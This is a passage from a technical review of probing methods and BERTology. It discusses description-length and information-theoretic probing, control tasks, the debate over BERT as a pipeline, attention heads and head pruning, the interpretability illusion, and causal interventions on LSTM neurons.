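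Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice does transmit the probe's weights. This code penalises large probes and removes neurons whose weights take more bits to transmit than they save in encoding the labels. The two codes gave similar results, which suggests that whether a probe can learn from few examples and whether it can be small both reflect how regularly the labels relate to the hidden states.

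They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers. The lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

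At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A vector at that layer depends only on the word itself, which determines the random tag but not always the real one, since a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. Yet the code for the random tags was nearly twice as long. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

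The measure also separated trained from untrained networks. On a different set of part-of-speech data, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits, respectively. Description length still depends on the probe's design and the dataset, and no threshold in bits determines whether a network "represents" a property. *Pareto Probing* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel, Naomi Saphra and two colleagues, treats a probe's accuracy and complexity as separate measures. It recommends comparing networks across a range of probes, keeping only the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity.

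### The objection from information theory

Pimentel had already made a more radical objection to the search for simple, selective probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that if probing is supposed to measure how much information hidden states contain about a property, the answer is known before anyone trains a probe. With $T$ for the property, $S$ for the sentence and $R$ for the network's hidden states, the argument goes as follows:

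1. The amount that hidden states encode about a property is the mutual information $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the hidden states.
2. The network computes its hidden states from the sentence alone. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more information about the property than the sentence does, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
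3. Different sentences produce different hidden states. There are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely.
4. It is therefore possible in principle to reconstruct the sentence from the hidden states. Applied in this direction, the same inequality gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$.
5. The two quantities are equal. BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

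The argument ignores that computers store numbers with limited precision, but its main point holds anyway. It applies to BERT and to any other network that gives different sentences different representations, including one with random weights, so it fits Zhang and Bowman's results well.

The first premise also leads Pimentel and colleagues to recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. An imperfect probe underestimates the mutual information because it leaves more uncertainty than necessary. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because, in their view, the two amount to the same thing.

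Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves remembering many words. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their larger probe often mistook singular names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, for plurals. They suspected that the probe was combining separate cues in a way the network did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that such errors are a reason to use a better probe, and that the more selective probes made more errors overall.

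Their own experiments compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. The initial uncertainty about English parts of speech was 3.61 bits per word. Probes reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT's advantage in English was 12.2%, the largest among the eleven languages tested.

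In six of the eleven languages, however, the probe predicted parts of speech slightly worse with BERT than with fastText. This would be impossible if the measurements were exact, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. The experiment thus measured how much a particular probe could learn from the available examples, which can differ from how much information the hidden states contain.

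### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge another reading of probing results, in which BERT makes syntactic information easier to extract rather than adding any. They leave defining "easier" to future work. One candidate is Voita and Titov's code length, which is shorter when a property takes less data or a smaller probe to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a more general definition. It rejects the first premise of the argument above by making information relative to an observer with limited abilities. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors the observer can use, for example all linear classifiers. The usable information that the hidden states $R$ provide about a property $T$ is

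$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average cost in bits that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it receives $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information and Pimentel's conclusion follows. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$ it doesn't, because the data processing inequality no longer holds and computation can create usable information.

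Suppose that a hidden state contains two independent numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. The two numbers determine the property, so the mutual information between the state and the property is one bit. A linear classifier can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer computes a number that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match, a linear classifier can read the property from that number. The linearly usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same. Decryption similarly increases the information a reader can use, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

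*Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea to baselines. Researchers often train one probe on hidden states and another on simple word vectors, then subtract the second score from the first. But the hidden states may make some new information usable while making the identity of the word harder to recover, and the two effects can cancel out. Conditional probing gives both probes the word vector, and gives one of them the hidden state as well and the other zeros in its place. If the probe with the hidden state scores higher, the hidden state must have supplied information that the word vector did not already supply in usable form.

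I find the reply convincing as a defence of probing, though it comes at a price.

Whether a network represents a property now depends on the set of predictors chosen, and the mathematics does not determine that choice. One reasonable choice is a set that resembles what the network's own later layers can compute. Pimentel and colleagues hint at this when they credit Saphra and Lopez with arguing that simple probes can show whether information is structured so that whatever later uses the hidden states could easily exploit it. Only an intervention can show whether the network does exploit it.

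### Belinkov's review and newer models

Belinkov concludes in his review of these disputes that probing supports relative claims better than absolute ones. A researcher can show that a property is easier to extract from one layer or network than from another, but can hardly show that a network's representation of it is good in itself. He advises researchers to report lower and upper bounds and to use control tasks for properties of words. He recommends control datasets, in which the property never varies, for properties of sentences. A network trained on such data has no reason to learn the property, yet Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could still predict it from the network's hidden states.

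Belinkov also warned that researchers had hardly studied how the choice of probing data affects results. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives an example from newer models, including some from the Qwen family. Its probes predicted learners' language proficiency from their writing. Their average score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.587 on texts from the same collections as the training data. On texts from other collections it was 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. The probes apparently relied on cues such as a text's topic and language.

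*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), the largest recent test of selectivity, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. The probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, or base word, such as *walk* for *walked*. Selectivity was 40 to 60 percentage points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, even in early layers where linear probes predicted lexemes with 80% to 100% accuracy. As in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were more selective than those with a hidden layer.

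Li and Subramani take the lexeme result as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random label in the control task, so a probe that recognises the form can solve both tasks. Selectivity should therefore be low whether or not the network groups *walk* with *walked*.

Researchers have also come to use random networks as a control for methods other than probing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. In the paper's main example, a simple probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT with random weights. The paper proposes testing any finding against a randomised copy of the network. It credits early probing studies, including that of Conneau and colleagues, with foreshadowing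 the idea. When applied to probes, the test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that splits hidden states into many features. But the outcome varies with the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for meaning in small groups of a hidden state's dimensions, finds none of its 175 target features in random versions of two models and 11 in a third.

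Control tasks, too, have spread from NLP to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes and credits Hewitt and Liang. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a property of hidden states rather than words. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run would succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. They therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 cases. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen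 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

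## What do BERT's layers and attention heads do?

While some researchers argued about what probes measure, others used them to study BERT's layers. Researchers also recorded which words BERT's attention heads attend to, and in some experiments they removed heads to find out how many a network needs. Most of this work, known as BERTology, dates from 2019 to 2021.

### Does BERT work like a pipeline?

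Many older language systems ran separate programs in sequence. One labelled parts of speech, another used the labels to work out the sentence's grammar, and later ones determined who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) claimed that the same steps appear in BERT in the same order, from lower to higher layers.

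They used edge probing, which applies one type of probe to many tasks. The probe receives BERT's hidden states for one or two spans (words or groups of neighbouring words) and predicts a label for them. For a grammatical relation, it might receive the hidden states for *keys* and *are* from *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* and have to identify *keys* as the subject. It gets no hidden states from the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the other words must already be in the hidden states it receives.

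In most earlier studies, researchers trained a separate probe on each layer. Tenney and colleagues gave a single probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training set the weights. For token $i$ and task $\tau$, the probe's input is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 is the word's vector before BERT has added any context. The weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ come from a softmax, and $\gamma_\tau$ scales the whole mixture. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

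$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

A task with half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 10 has its centre of gravity at layer 7, even though layer 7 gets no weight.

A layer can receive a large weight without adding anything that the lower layers lack. Tenney and colleagues therefore also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. The difference score $\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement that comes with layer $\ell$, and the "expected layer" averages the layer numbers in proportion to these improvements:

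$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

They applied both measures to the 24-layer version of BERT. According to their results, BERT encodes parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order is an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", probes limited to the lower layers labelled *Toronto* as a place. The label changed to an organisation (the team) only after probes with access to higher layers had identified *Toronto* as the object of "smoked".

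Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky reviewed more than 150 studies in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) and treated much of this picture as settled. They reported a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. They also wrote that the lower layers hold most information about word order, that the last layers are the most specific to the training task and, following Tenney and colleagues, that information about meaning is spread across the whole network. Li and Subramani still cited the review in 2025 for the view that different layers specialise in different levels of linguistic structure.

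### The case against the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and found it inconclusive. They began with a study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), who ran Conneau and colleagues' ten probing tasks on each layer of the 12-layer BERT and concluded that surface information is at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Probes for sentence length and word content did best on layers 3 and 4, but the three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peaked in the same range. The differences between layers could also be tiny. For tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

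Part of this overlap depends on how one classifies the tasks. Jawahar and colleagues counted tense, subject number and object number as semantic, but Niu and colleagues concede that these are arguably matters of grammar. Moving them to the syntactic group leaves only two semantic tasks, odd man out (which peaks at layer 12) and coordination inversion (layer 9). No syntactic task then peaks above layer 9. The regrouped results fit the pipeline better, though two tasks are weak evidence for any claim about meaning.

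Niu and colleagues then tested Tenney's two measures. Across the eight tasks, the centre of gravity correlates only weakly with the order of the pipeline ($r = 0.319$, where 1 would be a perfect match), which could easily be chance. The expected layer correlates very strongly ($r = 0.933$), but they argue that it can't be interpreted as a position because it depends on how widely a task's information is spread as well as where it is.

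In an invented example, task A gets all its improvement equally from layers 1 to 5, so its expected layer is 3. Task B gets half its improvement equally from those five layers and the other half equally from layers 6 to 24, so its expected layer is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 15 = 9$. Task B appears to come six layers later, although the same five layers contribute most to both tasks.

Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by how much each one added and compared this ranking with depth, which avoids averaging layer numbers. A value of 1 in the table means every layer adds less than the one below it, and −1 means every layer adds more. If BERT worked like a pipeline, the values should fall from the top of the table to the bottom.

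| Task | What the probe predicts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Noun, verb and so on | 0.659 |
| Constituents | Type of phrase | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | Grammatical relation between two words | 0.493 |
| Entities | Person, place, organisation and so on | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | A phrase's part in the event described | 0.333 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 0.428 |
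| Proto-roles | Properties of a participant, such as acting on purpose | 0.370 |
| Relations | How two things are connected, such as cause and effect | 0.261 |

The values do tend to fall, but coreference comes out "earlier" than constituents. All the values are positive, so even tasks that involve meaning gain most from the lower layers. Six of the eight tasks gain most from layer 1. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit another description equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information more evenly spread. This description is consistent with a tendency in the averages, but not with a series of stages in which one kind of analysis finishes before the next begins.

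They also built a probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights over tokens as well as layers for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense. The choice of token was more stable. To predict tense, the probe gave most weight to the verb or its ending at almost every layer. To predict tree depth, it favoured prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3, although a pipeline would label both at the same stage.

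Other studies of BERT support a weaker version of the claim. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but its closer analysis of parts of speech did not show a neat pipeline. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed information about a property from one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT's word predictions became. Removing information about parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, even though probes could extract that information from every layer with more than 80% accuracy. Removing information about entities also did the most damage near the top, as the pipeline would suggest.

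### Layers in newer models

Researchers still use the pipeline to describe recent models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports an emerging consensus that large language models process syntax before meaning, and its own geometric measurements partly confirm this.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) studies only the geometry of the hidden states, without trained probes, so the objection that a probe has learned the task does not apply. In BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, it finds tokens that it likens to repelling magnets. These are very often function words, such as *the* and *of*, in early layers, and less often in later ones. The paper takes this as a sign of early syntax, a transition in the middle, and "hints" of meaning later on. But a network can separate function words from other words without analysing sentence structure, so the pattern only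 loosely resembles a pipeline.

Li and Subramani's results for 25 models fit the idea of successive stages less well. Linear probes predicted the inflection of English words with about 90% to 100% accuracy throughout the layers, so the models evidently keep grammatical information long after the layer where a probe can first extract it. The probes identified the base word less accurately at higher layers, with the sharpest decline in BERT and similar models. In Turkish, accuracy on base words fell from 95% to 25% on average.

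### What attention heads attend to

Researchers can inspect attention weights directly, without training a probe. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, did this for all 144 heads of the smaller BERT. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier that, for each word, predicts the other word receiving the most attention. They checked these predictions against newspaper sentences annotated with grammatical relations. For example, if a head predicted *the* for *cabinet* in *the cabinet*, it had correctly identified the noun's determiner. They also tested each relation in the opposite direction, in this case from *the* to *cabinet*.

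A head can score well on some relations just by attending to the next word, because *the* usually stands close to its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-distance rule, such as "choose the word one place to the right". *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method and baseline on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads, with different annotated sentences. The table gives the best head's percentage accuracy on each relation.

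| Relation | Clark and colleagues, best head | Baseline | Htut and colleagues, best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The two studies agree closely on which grammatical relations heads identify well. The best heads for direct objects are right more than twice as often as the positional rule, while the best heads for adjectives are only slightly better than it. Subject and verb, the pair on which agreement depends, are a fairly weak case. In a BERT with random weights, the best heads for subjects and direct objects scored only 16.8% and 12.9%, so these patterns come from training.

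Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing but may be far apart. They counted how often a head attended most from one expression to an earlier one that it corefers with. Head 4 in layer 5 did so in 65% of cases. Choosing the nearest candidate was right in 27% of cases, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right in 52%. A rule-based system that also compared gender and number reached 69%. The result is impressive for a single head, because BERT had received no training on coreference.

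None of these heads is a general parser. The best one in Clark's study linked 34.5% of words correctly across all relations, compared with 26.3% for a rule that links every word to its right-hand neighbour. Htut and colleagues tried to build complete parse trees by treating a head's attention weights as link strengths and computing the maximum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the greatest total strength. These trees were not much better than a simple chain of neighbouring words, even though they were built using the correct root word from the annotation and the chain was not.

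Hewitt and Manning had extracted much better trees from BERT's hidden states with their structural probe. One explanation for the gap is that the information is spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe that combines the attention weights of all the heads:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k} w_k \alpha_{ij}^k + u_k \alpha_{ji}^k\right)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$, $\alpha_{ij}^k$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$, and the probe learns only $w_k$ and $u_k$. In a second version, each head's importance also depended on the two words, so the probe could rely on the determiner head for *the* and *cabinet*. This version linked 77% of words correctly. Some of that success comes from the words themselves, but the same probe did much worse with attention weights from a largely untrained BERT.

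Niu and colleagues note that researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a network's predictions at all, in papers such as *Is Attention Interpretable?* and *Attention is not not Explanation* (both 2019).

### Attention to the separator token

BERT's input consists of two pieces of text, with a separator token after each. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to these separators. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token input, the two separators would together receive about 1/64 of it.

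Clark and colleagues suggest that heads use the separator as a "no-op", which in programming is an instruction that does nothing. For example, head 10 in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, but for words that are not nouns, it mostly attends to the separator. The evidence counts against another possible explanation, that the separators collect a summary of the text for other heads to use. If they did, heads should attend broadly from the separators to the rest of the text, but more than 90% of the attention from a separator goes to itself and the other separator.

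They supported this reading by calculating how much BERT's training error would change if the attention to a token changed slightly. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing that attention has very little effect on the error.

A head might need a no-op because the softmax makes its attention weights add up to one, so it must attend to some token even when none is relevant. If the head attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

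Researchers later described the same kind of behaviour in GPT-type models, where heads often concentrate on the first token of a text whatever that token is. They call such tokens attention sinks. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), which studies attention in a simplified mathematical model, gives the same basic explanation. Heads that do not focus on the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones. One remedy it examines, called softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

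$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(x_j)}{1 + \sum_l \exp(x_l)}$$

When three tokens all score −4, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of one third. Softmax-1 gives each about 0.017, so the head contributes almost nothing. In the simplified model, switching to softmax-1 reduced heads' attention to irrelevant tokens. This result does not prove that BERT's separators serve the same purpose, but Clark's evidence from head 10 and from the training error also suggests that they do.

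### Removing heads

Attention patterns are correlational evidence. To find out which heads matter, researchers removed some of them. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did this in transformers that translate from English. The part of the network that processes the English sentence, the encoder, had 48 heads in six layers. For each layer, they first estimated how much each head contributed to the network's choice of words. A few heads contributed far more than the rest, and most of these had one of three functions:

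- Positional heads gave their highest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads found a particular grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a positional rule.
- One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In the network trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word.

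The best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time in a network trained to translate subtitles into Russian, but only 45% of the time in one trained on other text. Voita and colleagues suggest that translating subtitles requires more attention to the subject because subtitles contain more first- and second-person subjects, so the form of the Russian verb varies more.

They then multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$, so that a gate of zero removes the head. Ideally, training would reduce the number of open gates directly, but that number changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random and penalised the probability that it was open:

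$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ removes more heads. By the end of training, almost every gate was either fully open or fully closed.

In the subtitle network, they removed 44 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.25 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. On the other, more complex set of texts, they removed 38 heads and lost 0.15 points. With 17 heads left, the subtitle network still had heads for every function they had identified. The specialised heads were removed last, which is causal evidence that they matter for translation.

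The pruning experiment is weaker evidence that the other heads do nothing. The encoder continued to train while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over the functions of those that disappeared. This did happen, and some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment shows that a network can work with few heads, but not that the original network didn't use the rest. Heads that are unnecessary at the end may also help a network learn. Networks that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch with the reduced number of heads usually translated worse than the pruned ones.

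Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), removed heads from trained networks, including BERT, without retraining them. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites this work and Voita's as evidence that many heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Kovaleva and colleagues, in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), found that many of BERT's heads share the same few attention patterns, and that switching off certain heads improved its results on some tasks. The remaining heads could not adapt in these experiments, so the results are better evidence of redundancy in the original network than results obtained with retraining.

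*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* also classifies Clark's study as "mechanistic interpretability", a term Clark and colleagues did not use. Mechanistic interpretability researchers cited the head studies early on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which is about heads that help a model continue repeated text, cites the papers by Voita, Clark and Htut.

### The interpretability illusion

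Researchers studying image networks often worked out what a neuron does by looking at the images that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this method on BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, citing *Zoom In* among the work that had made the method look promising. They represented each sentence by a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer, treated each number as a neuron, and read the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron.

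In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, for instance "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?" The neuron seemed to detect questions about song titles. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each dataset suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations were unrelated.

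To check whether this was typical, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

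Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region in each dataset. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Finally, people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

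Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some evidence of directions with a stable meaning. They sorted the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each band. In a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce if the datasets were independent. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

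*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites their paper and applies the phrase "interpretability illusion" to activation patching, a method that changes a model's activations. It argues that patching can also mislead when researchers copy only selected directions of an activation from one run to another. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the paper's definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the experiments trained and evaluated the method.

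## How can one test whether a model uses what a probe finds?

A probe can find information that does not affect a network's output. To rule this out, researchers began to change or delete the information that probes had found.

### Properties that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy introduced the control datasets that Belinkov later recommended. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help the networks with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large random sample. They built similar datasets for number, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

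The probes did almost equally well in both cases. They predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy from an LSTM trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% from one trained on the random sample. Guessing would score 50%. Across four types of network and three properties, the largest difference was 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%. That was still above chance, and accuracy still depended little on whether tense could help with the training task.

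They also trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it far more often than chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have the capacity.

### Correcting a hidden state

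Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already used probes to change hidden states. They studied the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word, with probes that predicted whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM later preferred the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The researchers therefore intervened there:

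1. Run the LSTM up to the subject and pause it.
2. Let the probes predict the verb's number from the LSTM's hidden states and memory cells.
3. Compute the probe's error $L$ against the correct answer, and move each state $h$ a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$h' = h - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

4. Let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence from the altered states.

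The LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences (from 32 to 35 correct out of 41) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences (from 261 to 279 out of 369). The second increase is stronger evidence because the set of ordinary sentences was so small. Before the intervention, the LSTM gave *suggest* a slightly higher score than *suggests* after *An official estimate issued in 2003*. The intervention made *suggest* much less likely and left the scores of the other words almost unchanged.

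The researchers had to supply the correct answer, so the method can't improve a language model in practice. But the result is causal evidence that the model's choice of verb depends on the directions the probes had learned. If the probes had only memorised words, following their gradients should not have helped.

### Changing single neurons

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues intervened on individual neurons in LSTMs they had trained to translate United Nations documents from English into five languages. To find important neurons without linguistic labels, they ranked each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another network, on the assumption that separately trained networks learn similar things. In an English-Spanish network, setting the top 50 of 500 neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score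 by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50.

Bau and colleagues credit the assumption to a 2016 study of image networks. *Zoom In* made a similar claim about recurring features more than a year after their paper, so this idea from vision reached NLP well before the Distill project.

They then tried to control the translations by changing neuron activations, which researchers now call steering. To turn a past-tense verb into the present, they set the neuron that best predicted tense to a value calculated from its average activations for the two tenses. This worked for 67% of past-tense verbs, and the reverse change worked for 49% of present-tense verbs. Changing a word's number succeeded in at most 37% of cases and changing its gender in 21%, even with five neurons. The researchers suspect that the network spreads these two properties over more neurons.

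Some of the settings were extreme. The values in a standard LSTM's hidden state lie between −1 and 1, but to put *The committee supported the efforts of the authorities* into the present tense, the tense neuron was set to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, which does not usually mark tense. The experiment shows that these neurons can change the tense of a translation, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at their normal values.

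Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated each of the 1,300 units in Gulordava's LSTM in turn by setting it to zero. Two units stood out, one that mattered only for plural subjects and one only for singular ones. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with plural subjects, like *The boys near the car greet the guy*, fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with singular subjects, like *The boy near the cars greets the guy*, fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

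When the verb came soon after the subject, ablating any single unit did not reduce accuracy much. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that track the number of the most recent noun, which is enough to predict the verb's number in short sentences. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on these sentences significantly more than ablating ten random units.

The researchers also worked out how units 776 and 988 keep their information past an attractor. An LSTM updates each memory cell $C_t$ by the rule

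$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new content, the forget gate $f_t$ determines how much of the old content stays, and the input gate $i_t$ determines how much of the new content enters. Using a probe for sentence structure, they found a unit, number 1150, that is active from the subject until the verb. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. While unit 1150 is active, the number of *boys* therefore stays in memory and the number of *car* can't replace it.

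This study combined a probe, ablations and a reading of the weights to explain one computation, and called the result a "neural circuit". It appeared a year before *Zoom In*. It cites neuroscience as its inspiration rather than research on image networks, and one of its authors, Stanislas Dehaene, is a neuroscientist. Giulianelli and colleagues had also borrowed a technique from neuroscience, training a probe at one moment and testing it at others. Dieuwke Hupkes, who had introduced diagnostic classifiers, worked on both papers.

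### Iterative nullspace projection

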